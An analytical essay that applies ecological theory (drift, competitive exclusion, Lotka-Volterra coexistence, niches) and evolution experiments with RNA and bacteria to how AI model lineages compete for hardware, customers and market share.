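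Drift would be extremely slow in a large population of AI agents. If 33 million agents were each replaced once a day, 2N generations would take about 180,000 years. But companies choose the replacements, and one company may replace a million copies at once, so N should count independent decisions rather than agents. If 50 companies each switched every three months to the model used by a randomly chosen member of the group, they would all be using one model after about 25 years, even if all the models were equally good. A model that nobody was running could still return if someone had kept the file.

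Chance can also eliminate a better lineage before it becomes established. Suppose each copy leaves 1.1 successors on average, with the usual random variation. A lineage that starts with one copy dies out about 82% of the time, compared with about 14% for one that starts with ten. Once a lineage is well established, selection generally outweighs drift if the lineage's advantage per generation is much larger than 1/N.

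*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) reports a similar shift from luck to selection in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agents met in random pairs, and one told the other its name for an object, either "Dog" or "Cat". The listener could use what it had heard when choosing a name later. With 8 agents, the winning name varied from run to run. With 800, a slight bias made "Cat" win consistently. The experiment tracked how names spread among a fixed set of agents, while a later section covers the loss of lineages among agents that copy themselves.

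### Which law copied AI workers would follow

An AI company starts each copy from a stored file, so it can start a new copy as easily when ten are running as when ten million are. If customers order 100 sessions of A and 200 of B every hour, and each session lasts an hour, B will make up two-thirds of the running copies for as long as the orders continue. This is the p = 0 case of the growth law, because the copies already running don't affect how many new ones start. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry show that lineages in this case coexist in proportion to their efficiencies.

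Existing copies affect growth once their earnings pay for more copies. In the contract-review example, the price of an hour's work halves each time the number of copies quadruples, so the total earnings of N copies are proportional to √N. A lineage that spent all its earnings on hardware at a fixed price would therefore grow with p = ½. If A and B had separate customers, each would lower only its own price, and both would survive.

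If A and B review the same contracts, however, the price depends on their combined number. Copies of both earn the same, so the lineage that turns its earnings into new copies more efficiently displaces the other. A chip shortage has the same effect, because it raises hardware costs for everyone. Survival then depends on whether each lineage has a niche, meaning tasks or conditions in which it does better than its rivals.

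Training costs favour large lineages. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year to keep a model competitive, and each copy brings in $2 an hour more than it costs to run. A copy running continuously contributes about $17,500 a year, so a lineage needs about 57,000 copies to cover that cost. A smaller lineage falls behind unless investors pay the difference. This resembles Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, although here the benefit comes from sharing a cost. The economist Brian Arthur described a similar contrast between resource-based businesses, which face diminishing returns, and knowledge-based ones, whose returns increase with size. An AI lineage needs both scarce hardware and costly knowledge, so diminishing and increasing returns could partly cancel out.

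The evidence on collaboration between AI agents is thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each doubling of the team reduced failures by about 2–5% on a test of writing software exploits and by about 7–20% on difficult web searches. A curve fitted to only three team sizes is weak evidence of how teams of thousands would perform.

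These gains would matter less for paid work than for the population in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where one success lets every member add new agents. Sixteen agents working together for one customer usually earn one fee, so they could earn more by working separately if the team is only slightly better than a single agent.

Market shares offer some indirect evidence. In Lambert and Brand's figures, Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% to 69% in 25 months. Its number of new adaptations, relative to all its rivals combined, doubled about every three months. Either ordinary exponential growth with a large advantage or growth that speeds up with size could produce that rise. But Meta's early lead among open models did not last, which counts against a p far above 1 in that market.

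A growth advantage also has to last. B needed six years to catch up with A, and in that time A's developer could release several new models. If the two lineages took turns growing 10% faster, their shares would rise and fall without either taking over. Exponential growth eliminates the lineage with the lower long-run average growth rate, so a developer can survive a bad year if its next model is good enough and some of its customers have stayed.

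## When competing lineages exclude each other and when they coexist

Two AI models can compete for years without either driving the other out, as long as each has some work it does better. If they do exactly the same work, one of them should eventually lose all of it. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) wrote in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* that "complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations live in the same place and in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually replace the other.

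Ecologists often name the principle after Georgii Gause, a Russian biologist who published experiments on competing microbes in 1934. Hardin thought this was unfair to earlier writers. Gause had credited the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra with the theory, and the American naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated the idea clearly in 1904.

Hardin illustrated competitive exclusion with a savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each depositor's balance. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually ends up with all the money, but if the two start with equal savings, it takes about 47,000 years for that depositor to hold 99% of it. A difference that small can matter in competition between species, but AI developers replace their models long before it could matter in competition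 between models.

### The lineage that can pay the highest rent

In the 1980s the ecologist David Tilman worked out a rule for which species wins when a single resource limits them all. Each species needs a certain level of the resource, which Tilman called R*, for its births to balance its deaths. When plants compete for nitrogen, for example, a species spreads and uses up more nitrogen as long as the soil contains more than its R*. The species with the lowest R* keeps spreading after the others have stopped, leaving too little nitrogen for them to survive.

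AI copies compete for hardware, and the scarcer it is, the higher its rent. For them, breaking even at the highest rent is the equivalent of surviving on the lowest level of a resource. Suppose an hour on a chip brings in $5 when it runs lineage A, $4.80 when it runs B and $4 when it runs C. At a rent of $3, operators want more chips for all three. Their bidding pushes the rent above $4, and C's operators stop renewing their contracts. Above $4.80, B's operators stop too, and at $5 only A is still running.

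Whether a lineage survives depends on its earnings per chip, not on its total earnings or early growth. A copy that earned $12 an hour but needed three chips would drop out along with C. Even if C had multiplied fastest when chips rented for $1, perhaps because it was the easiest to install, it would still be the first to drop out.

Unlike an extinct plant, B can come back. If B is free to use and A's owner charges a licence fee of more than 20 cents an hour, operators will switch back to B. Every running copy could therefore belong to A's lineage while A's owner collected very little.

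Hardin found similar reasoning in an 1883 book review by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, which criticised Cournot. Bertrand argued that if two merchants sell identical goods, whichever cuts its price takes all the business, so each keeps undercutting the other. In the contract-review example, Cournot's model left two lineages charging a third more than running cost. On Bertrand's reasoning, competition between two would be enough to bring the price down to running cost. His argument requires each seller to have enough hardware to serve every customer. Few sellers do while chips are scarce, so Cournot's model is probably more accurate for now.

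### How much overlap two lineages can survive

Real competitors are seldom identical, and the equations that bear Lotka's and Volterra's names treat overlap as a matter of degree:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) ÷ K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) ÷ K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of copies in the two lineages. K₁ is the number that lineage 1 would settle at if it had the market to itself, and r₁ is its growth rate when it has very few copies. The overlap a₁₂ is the harm that one more copy of lineage 2 does to lineage 1, divided by the harm that one more copy of lineage 1 does. If a₁₂ is 0.8, ten new copies of lineage 2 take as much work from lineage 1's existing copies as eight new copies of lineage 1 would. K₂, r₂ and a₂₁ are the corresponding quantities for lineage 2.

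Both lineages survive if each can recover when it is almost gone. Suppose lineage 2 has the market nearly to itself, with K₂ copies. Lineage 1 can grow from a handful of copies if K₁ is greater than a₁₂K₂. In the reverse situation, lineage 2 can grow if K₂ is greater than a₂₁K₁. Together these give the condition for coexistence:

a₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/a₂₁

Suppose lineage 1 could support 110,000 copies alone and lineage 2 could support 100,000, so K₁/K₂ is 1.1. If the overlap is 0.8 in both directions, the condition 0.8 < 1.1 < 1.25 holds and the lineages coexist. If the overlap is 0.95, the upper limit falls to 1.05, which is below 1.1, so lineage 2 dies out. The table shows the number of copies at which each lineage settles.

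| Overlap | Copies of lineage 1 | Copies of lineage 2 | Effective number of lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 80,000 | 60,000 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 83,000 | 33,000 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 105,000 | 5,000 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 110,000 | 0 | 1 |

A 10% advantage decides the outcome when the lineages do nearly the same work, but it hardly matters when they do different work. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition and affect only how soon the population sizes settle.

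An overlap above 1 means a rival's copy harms a lineage more than another copy of its own does. This could happen if customers' tools worked with only one model, so that each extra copy made its own lineage more useful. With an overlap of 1.2 in both directions, neither lineage could grow from a few copies while the other held the market, so whichever got established first would keep the market.

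### Equal competitors and protected ones

*Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (Chesson, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of forces that can help a weaker competitor. Equalising forces make the competitors more alike in overall strength, which moves K₁/K₂ towards 1. Stabilising forces make each species limit itself more than it limits its rivals, which lowers the overlap. A species that becomes rare then meets less competition and recovers.

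Being equally good at the same tasks isn't enough for two models to coexist indefinitely. Neither has an advantage, but nothing helps a model recover after bad luck reduces its numbers, so drift, described in the previous section, eventually eliminates one of them. Chesson calls this unstable coexistence, in which diversity slowly decays.

One change can raise a model's capacity, which helps it survive, and also increase its overlap with a competitor, which hurts it. Suppose a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Before the training, the weaker model could support 95,000 copies alone, the stronger one could support 110,000, and their overlap was 0.8. In competition, the weaker model would keep about 19,000 copies. Distillation raises its capacity to 105,000, but it also raises the overlap to 0.97 by making the two models more similar. The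 weaker model then dies out despite its higher capacity, because the overlap is too large.

#### Changing conditions

A lake can hold dozens of species of algae that all need the same few nutrients, perhaps partly because conditions change before any one species can displace the others. But this fluctuation lets competing species coexist in the long run only if it helps whichever one is rare.

Long hardware contracts could have this effect. Suppose A is the better model in odd quarters and B in even ones. A fifth of all contracts expire each quarter, and the better model wins twice as many of the new ones for each copy it already has. When B is nearly gone, it grows by 20% in a good quarter, because it keeps 80% of its contracts and wins new ones equal to another 40%. In a bad quarter it keeps 80% and wins 10%, so it shrinks by 10%. Over two quarters B grows by 8%, and A would do the same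 if it were rare. If every contract expired every quarter, B would double and then halve, so it would never recover.

#### Separate places

Ecologists have many explanations for diversity and often cannot tell which applies. Tilman remarked that nobody knew how hundreds of plant species coexist in a hectare of rainforest. One of his explanations is that the relative supply of two or more limiting resources varies from place to place.

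Suppose an hour's work takes model A one chip and two units of electricity, while model B needs two chips and one unit. Where a chip costs $3 and a unit of electricity $1, A costs $5 to run and B costs $7. Where a chip costs $1 and a unit of electricity $3, A costs $7 and B costs $5. Both models would survive if each place had its own customers. But a customer can send a request to another continent in a fraction of a second, so distance offers little protection from competitors unless the law or the need for a very fast answer keeps the work local.

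#### Parasites

A disease that infects only one species spreads more easily when that species is common. The same may be true of attacks on AI models. An attacker who finds a sequence of words that takes over one copy can use it on every other copy of that model, so the most popular model is the most rewarding target.

In the rent example, A earns 20 cents an hour more than B. Suppose attacks cost each copy 50 cents an hour multiplied by its lineage's share of the population. When A has a 70% share, it loses 35 cents and B loses 15, which cancels A's advantage and keeps the shares stable. If the multiplier were 10 cents instead of 50, attacks could never cancel A's advantage, and B would disappear. Even at 50 cents, attacks would not protect B if the same words worked on both models.

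### Counting niches for AI workers

Work differs by occupation, and the US government's classification lists 867 occupations. Models also run better on some makes of chip than on others, with perhaps half a dozen makes that matter. China, the United States and the European Union have different rules about AI and data. There are far fewer niches than the 15,000 or more combinations of occupation, chip and jurisdiction, because many occupations need the same skills and most combinations are too small to cover the cost of their own model. In the previous section's example, a developer with training costs of $1 billion a year needed about 57,000 copies to break even.

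Current spending is much less varied than the list of occupations. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks what its American business customers spend on AI. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%. The effective number of departments is therefore below 1.9. But customer support's share had been only 0.8% in June, which shows that new niches can open quickly.

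National borders seem to separate AI models less than one might expect. Chinese and American models compete on the request-routing service OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November, six of its nine most used models were Chinese and three were American, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). The six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. Governments could still create separate niches by banning foreign models from some kinds of work.

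Customers' trust could protect a small lineage or a large one. A company that competes with Google may not want to give Google's models its plans, and a cautious bank may pay for a second supplier in case the first one fails. Both choices help less common models, but people also tend to trust what they already know, which helps common ones. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that the most successful ems would know each other well and discriminate against less common ones.

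### How many originals would supply the workers

Hanson calls all the copies of one human original a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He also thinks that once 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. He therefore expects the number of originals to be tiny compared with the human population but large enough for strong competition.

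Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Inequality* gives a slightly lower figure, with most of the trillions of ems coming from a few hundred well-known clans. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, the way a few firms dominate each type of product. His evidence is a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. In most product categories, a few large brands held most of the market, but no brand had more than 75%. Hanson infers that probably no clan would hold more than a third of the em population.

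If he is right about that limit, the effective number of clans would be at least 3, and it could be much higher. Suppose there were 1,000 clans, and the second-largest was half the size of the largest, the third-largest was a third of its size, and so on. The largest clan would then have 13% of the population, and the effective number would be about 34. Hanson expects the sizes of em firms to follow roughly this pattern. However, food brands are only a loose guide to workers, and a brand's share may depend heavily on advertising and shelf space.

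The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticised the book on Econlib (2016), thought employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. If employers in every occupation valued the same temperament that highly, clans would overlap more than Hanson supposes, and fewer would survive.

#### One general model or many specialists

Shulman proposed that one central em might do all its work through short-lived copies of itself. In *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that an em chosen for its average performance could fall well short of the best specialist in every job. Copies that learned different jobs might also be impossible to merge back into one mind.

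Suppose a general model earns $5 per chip-hour in both law and accounting. A legal specialist earns $6 in law and $3 in accounting, and an accounting specialist earns $3 in law and $6 in accounting. The general model has the highest average, at $5 against $4.50, but it loses each market to the specialist in that field.

But the general model's owner can adapt it to each job. If one version earns $6.50 in law and another earns $6.50 in accounting, they take both markets. The two versions coexist, as expected from ecological theory, but both descend from the same model. Niches can therefore keep workers varied even when all of them come from one lineage. Hanson accepts a limited form of this in an addendum to his reply, where he expects one intensely trained em to supply all the workers for some range of tasks.

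How wide that range becomes depends on how much it costs to adapt an existing model compared with starting another one. Human originals already differ in their talents, so an em company that needed a better accountant could scan one. An AI company would have to pay for a great deal of training to get a second general model, but even hobbyists can afford to adapt an existing one. AI may therefore end up with far fewer lineages than Hanson's em economy. Lambert and Brand reported that 69% of new adaptations of open models were based on Qwen, which fits this expectation.

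### How usage is split among model families

Several families of models share the market in 2026, but that alone does not show that they have separate niches. Hardin admitted that when two species keep coexisting, a believer in the competitive exclusion principle will assume some hidden difference between them and keep looking for it. He defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which also can't be tested by itself because no object is free of outside forces. Simha and colleagues (2022) add that Hardin had justified the principle with mainstream economics, so applying it to a market partly repeats economists' own reasoning. Better evidence of niches would be different models leading in different kinds of work, or customers paying for several models at once.

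The leaders on OpenRouter differ depending on whether one counts tokens or spending. In the 30 days to 7 December 2026, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 61% of the tokens processed by the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The effective number of developers among those ten models was about 2.5. But OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that models with secret weights received nearly three-quarters of customers' spending, although open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November. Customers were paying about ten times as much per token for models with secret weights. Google and Anthropic were competing for the lead in spending, and Google moved ahead on 30 November for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

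There seem to be at least two niches, one for cheap bulk work and one for work where quality justifies the price. Token counts overstate the size of the bulk niche, because agents resend the same instructions and files to the model at every step. Such input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October.

The clearest displacement was within one family. Over those 30 days, use of the newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose by 141%, while use of the older one fell by 37%. Darwin expected this among species, writing in a passage Hardin quotes that each new variety will generally "press hardest on its nearest kindred", because they live in nearly the same way. A year earlier, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had led all models on OpenRouter with 12% of tokens, but by December 2026 no version of Grok was in the top ten.

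OpenRouter covers only part of the market, and large companies often buy directly from developers. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some may use each for different tasks, which would be a sign of niches, but others may be comparing the two or have departments that chose separately.

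Surveys by two venture capital firms found different leaders. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first with 32% of business use in mid-2025, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. OpenAI had held 50% at the end of 2023. These figures imply that the effective number of suppliers rose from less than 4 to about 4.5. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* measured spending and gave OpenAI about 56%, so the effective number was at most 3.2. It also found that different suppliers lead in different uses, as we would expect if the suppliers have separate niches.

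Businesses switch AI suppliers easily when performance, prices or data requirements change, according to Ramp data reported in Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). This weakens the protection that long contracts could give a model in a bad quarter.

People are still making most of these choices. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' use of AI follows the working week and falls sharply at weekends. OpenRouter attributes 79% of its November tokens to agents, but it identifies agents by their behaviour and notes that a person may be supervising closely. A manager can keep a second supplier out of caution or stay with a familiar one out of habit. If companies let software choose the cheapest adequate model for every request, lineages that depend on habit would lose that business, and those that depend on caution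 would keep it only if someone programmed the software to use a second supplier.

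## Selection for fast replicators in test tubes and bacterial cultures

Biologists have run competitions among replicating molecules and among bacteria, with no customers, managers or contracts to protect any lineage. They start with one type, let it multiply in a small container, move a sample to fresh food and repeat. Copying errors produce new types, and those that multiply fastest become more common. In some experiments one type took over, while in others several types coexisted for thousands of generations, even though they had seemed to have only one food.

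### RNA selected for copying speed

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, a chain-like molecule similar to DNA, and an enzyme called Qβ replicase copies them. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put this RNA in a tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of new RNA. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the liquid to a fresh tube, and they made 74 such transfers. Any type of RNA that multiplied less than 12.5-fold between transfers therefore declined in number each time. To keep favouring the RNA that multiplied fastest, they shortened the time between transfers in steps to five minutes.

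In the tube, the RNA no longer needed its genes for the virus's coat or for the replicase, which the researchers supplied. Shorter molecules take less time to copy, so those that lost unnecessary stretches had an advantage. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer infect bacteria. By the ninth, two shorter sizes had replaced the full-length molecule. From the 38th onwards, the molecules were all one size, and they continued to get shorter.

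The final molecule had lost 83% of the original length. The replicase built RNA 2.6 times as fast when copying it as when copying the original, and each copy needed only 17% as much material, so new copies appeared 15 times as fast. These changes took about 14 hours of copying. Mills and colleagues sorted the molecules by size, which cannot separate molecules of equal length with slightly different sequences, so the final product may have been a mix of closely related molecules.

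Different conditions in the tube could favor different RNA. Spiegelman's group later added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that slows RNA copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that after 25 transfers, the RNA had gained three mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original RNA did.

The RNA became much faster at replicating in the tube but lost the abilities that had made it a virus. This illustrates, on a small scale, Bostrom's warning that evolution need not lead to good outcomes.

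### Hosts and parasites in droplets

Half a century later, Norikazu Ichihashi, Ryo Mizuuchi and their colleagues used the same enzyme and got a very different result. Their RNA had to provide its own replicase. It carried the gene for the enzyme's main part, and the surrounding liquid contained everything else needed to make a working enzyme. An RNA that lost the gene could not multiply alone, but it could still be copied by replicase made from other RNAs. The researchers called these RNAs "parasites" and the ones that supplied the enzyme "hosts".

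Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, started with a single type of host about 2,040 units long, in liquid divided into tiny droplets in oil. In each round, they allowed five hours of copying, replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones, and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split. Parasites only about 220 units long appeared within two rounds. *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* explains that in a well-mixed tube, parasites can exploit the hosts until the whole system dies out. The droplets prevented this because a parasite in one droplet cannot use the replicase in another, so hosts in parasite-free droplets multiply and make up for losses elsewhere.

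The hosts and parasites then evolved in response to each other. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of the original host and an early parasite, the parasite multiplied about 200-fold and the host less than twofold. The most common host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold when mixed with the same parasite. New kinds of parasite later arose from the new hosts. Two host lineages took turns dominating during the first 120 rounds, so someone who stopped the experiment at round 99 could have concluded that one had won.

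Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, continued the experiment to round 240 (1,200 hours in total). Until about round 190, three host lineages each swung between almost 100% of the hosts and too few to detect. After that, each stayed at 3% or more, and two parasite lineages persisted alongside them. Two more runs, started from the mixture at around round 75, also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting, but with different mutations.

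To find out why, the researchers measured how well each host's replicase copied each of the five RNAs. They used the results to simulate what would happen without one of the RNAs. One parasite could use only one host's replicase, while the other could use any host's.

| RNA removed | Usual result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Host 1 | Parasite B dies out |
| Host 2 | Parasite A dies out |
| Parasite A | Host 1 dies out |
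| Parasite B | Host 2 dies out, followed by parasite A |

Host 2 copied itself slightly faster than host 1 and resisted parasite B better, so it would have won if parasite A had not held it back. Without parasite B, host 1 won because parasite A harmed only host 2. A parasite that specialises in one host gives that host's rivals a chance, as in the earlier example of attacks on the most popular AI model. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* also found that two hosts with a parasite could last under a wider range of conditions than three hosts without one.

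The laboratory evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Removing host 2 eliminated parasite A, but the other removal tests failed because the missing RNA soon reappeared, through contamination or new mutations. When Mizuuchi and colleagues mixed isolated copies of all five RNAs, the third host soon died out and the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. The researchers suspect that an RNA they had not isolated was helping the third host survive.

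It is also hard to say which difference from the 1967 experiment mattered most. Mills and colleagues supplied the replicase, so no RNA could be a parasite on another. They also used open tubes instead of droplets and stopped after about 14 hours of copying, compared with 1,200 hours in the droplet experiment.

Coexisting replicators can also merge. In *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) started with separate RNAs that needed each other's enzymes and found that joined molecules evolved. A joined molecule is longer and slower to copy, but its genes stay together when a droplet divides.

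### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The longest-running experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* into 12 flasks, with a limited amount of glucose as the main food. According to the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium every day and freeze samples every 500 generations. To recover from each transfer, a population must grow 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings. In *Return of the coli*, Barrick (2025) reports that the experiment resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after moving from Texas back to Michigan State University.

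Competition for one scarce food in a well-mixed flask would be expected to lead to competitive exclusion, and takeovers do happen. Some of the populations began with a mutation that makes their colonies white instead of red on a test plate but doesn't affect growth in the flask. At 80,000 generations, Alexa Morton, who managed the laboratory in Texas, found a single red colony among about a hundred white ones in one of these populations. At 80,500 generations the colours were about equal, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. Since colour doesn't affect growth, some other mutation must have given the red bacteria an advantage. The change took less than four months of daily transfers. Some white bacteria may have remained, because a sample of 54 colonies could easily miss a minority of a few per cent.

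Other types have resisted takeover for much longer. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from frozen samples covering 60,000 generations and found that at least nine of the 12 populations had split into groups that did not displace each other (recounted in Markov 2017, *Evolution in an unchanging environment*). In some flasks the groups coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, while new mutations kept taking over within each group. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that such long coexistence is hard to explain as slow competition between rivals and probably reflects ecological differences.

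Every bacterium in these flasks descends from one strain, so the splits resemble two versions of one general AI model dividing law and accounting between them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one design can diversify than that independent designs will survive.

### Living on another type's waste

Researchers discovered the first of these splits by accident, when they noticed that bacteria from one flask formed both large and small colonies. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) traced the split to acetate, a waste product that the bacteria can also use as food. *E. coli* can grow faster on glucose if it releases more acetate, but the faster growers take longer to switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. A slower-growing type that switches quickly can therefore live on the acetate that the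 faster type releases. The two types coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, or about six years of daily transfers.

Ascensao, Denk and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if one of the two types disappears (*Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential*). They grew one type without the other, and it consistently split into two again. The new type shared several growth traits with the missing one but was not identical to it. Opportunities for growth in the flask, rather than luck in the original split, seem to have kept the number of types at two.

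A rare type often has some protection even without a well-defined niche. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, competed pairs of strains carrying mutations from early in Lenski's experiment. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and the advantage usually shrank as the strain spread. But a strain whose advantage falls from 10% to 4% as it spreads still eliminates its rival, only more slowly.

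Several types of bacteria can coexist on a constant food supply when some feed on the waste of others. In the 1980s, Robert Helling and his colleagues grew *E. coli* in a chemostat, a vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and outflow of used culture. *Acetate and glycerol are not uniquely suited for the evolution of cross-feeding* reports that coexisting types evolved in 11 of 15 such experiments and lasted for hundreds of generations. Frank Rosenzweig and others later worked out how three types coexisted in the best-studied experiment. One specialised in taking up scarce glucose and released acetate and glycerol, which fed the other two.

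All three came from one founding cell, and according to *Ex Uno Plures*, a variant resembling the glucose specialist was already fairly common by generation 340. In *E Unibus Plurum*, Kinnersley, Holben and Rosenzweig (2009) found only one large-scale change to the genome, a deletion in the most common type. *Fitness and Productivity Increase with Ecotypic Diversity among Escherichia coli Strains* found that more diverse communities of these types were fitter and more productive.

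The medium in Lenski's flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria that could eat it appeared in one population. According to the project's website, The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, none of the other 11 populations had evolved this ability after almost 60,000 generations.

The citrate eaters released other substances, including succinate and malate, and bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside them and evolved to grow on these substances. Turner, Blount and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, counted at least five resources in a flask that had started with one limiting food. The number of niches therefore depended partly on the bacteria themselves.

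### Still tubes and shaken tubes

Bacteria can also create niches by changing conditions in different parts of a container. In 1998, Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano published experiments with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a soil bacterium, in small tubes of broth. They left some tubes still, and the first bacteria to grow in these used up oxygen, leaving more near the surface than further down. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* explains that this opened new niches, and that populations in such tubes diversify within 3 to 10 days.

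Three main types of bacteria shared a still tube. The original type lived in the broth, and a "wrinkly spreader" formed a mat at the surface. A "fuzzy spreader" seemed to live at the bottom, but later researchers found that it forms rafts at the surface that repeatedly collapse and sink. Shaking the tubes mixed the broth and removed these separate places. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reports that uniform populations then did not evolve new types, and diverse ones lost their diversity.

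Shaking alone cannot explain why a single type wins, because Lenski's flasks and Helling's chemostats were also well mixed, yet types coexisted in them because one could feed on another's waste. A single winner seems most likely when mixing removes separate habitats and there is also no second food or specialised parasite that would let the competitors coexist.

Coexisting groups also take time to evolve. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* found none in any of several bacterial species after as many as 3,000 generations in well-mixed flasks. Lenski's populations took about 16,000 generations on average to produce a new group, so the shorter experiment may have ended too soon. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* followed yeast for 10,000 generations and questioned whether stable coexistence is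 as general as the bacterial results had suggested.

### How established types hold back newcomers

Wong and Good (2026), in *Ecological diversification in rapidly evolving populations*, used a mathematical model to study when a population splits. In its simplest form, two types compete for two foods, such as glucose and acetate. Let β be glucose's share of the food supply, and let α₁ and α₂ be the shares of their effort that types 1 and 2 devote to glucose. ΔX is type 2's advantage in taking up food overall. If new mutations are rare, type 2 settles at a share of

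f = (β − α₁) ÷ (α₂ − α₁) + β(1 − β)ΔX ÷ (α₂ − α₁)²

A result of 100% or more means that type 1 dies out. Suppose the food is half glucose, type 1 devotes 40% of its effort to glucose and type 2 devotes 60%. If neither type has an overall advantage, each makes up half the population. Type 2 takes over if it has an advantage of about 8%. If the types instead devote 10% and 90% of their effort to glucose, the same advantage raises type 2's share only from 50% to 53%. Type 1's protection from dying out grows this quickly because the formula squares the difference in effort.

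Large populations produce new mutations before earlier ones have finished spreading. In Wong and Good's simulations of a billion cells, many strains existed at once, but most belonged to a few groups whose members shared the same food preferences. The groups could last for thousands of generations while the strains within them appeared and died out.

A new group struggled to get started because the established group kept improving. A newcomer begins as a single cell, and any advantage it has shrinks while it is still rare. To catch up, it must come from an exceptionally fit parent or quickly gain more useful mutations. Even the newcomers that succeeded ended up with a smaller share than the formula predicts. A start-up with an AI model for a new kind of work could have the same problem if established models improve before it has many customers.

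Experiments in mice are consistent with this effect. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed a strain of *E. coli* that invaded the guts of mice. The invader split into new types that lasted more than 6,000 generations in mice that had no resident *E. coli*. When it shared the gut with a resident strain, one mutant after another took over the invading population, and bacteria also acquired genes from other bacteria. The comparison covers only a few mice, and gene transfer may have contributed to the difference.

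Competition between unrelated species can have a similar effect. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* found that *P. fluorescens*, the species Rainey and Travisano used, diversified more slowly when it shared its tubes with *E. coli*. But the paper cites earlier work in which competition between closely related strains sped up diversification, so an established competitor does not always reduce variety.

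### What the cultures lack

Because bacteria have no foresight, they can take a long time to exploit a new resource. Citrate was available in Lenski's flasks from the first day, but one population took about 31,000 generations to start using it, and the others never did. An AI developer can notice an unserved market and train a model for it, so AI lineages may find new niches much faster than bacteria do. However, established developers can also notice a newcomer's niche and copy its product.

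The experimenter also limits what a winning type can gain. The flask gets the same amount of glucose each day whichever type has taken over, and the winner cannot use its success to get a second flask. The owner of a successful AI lineage, however, can spend the profits on more chips, so an early lead is more valuable than it is in a bacterial culture.

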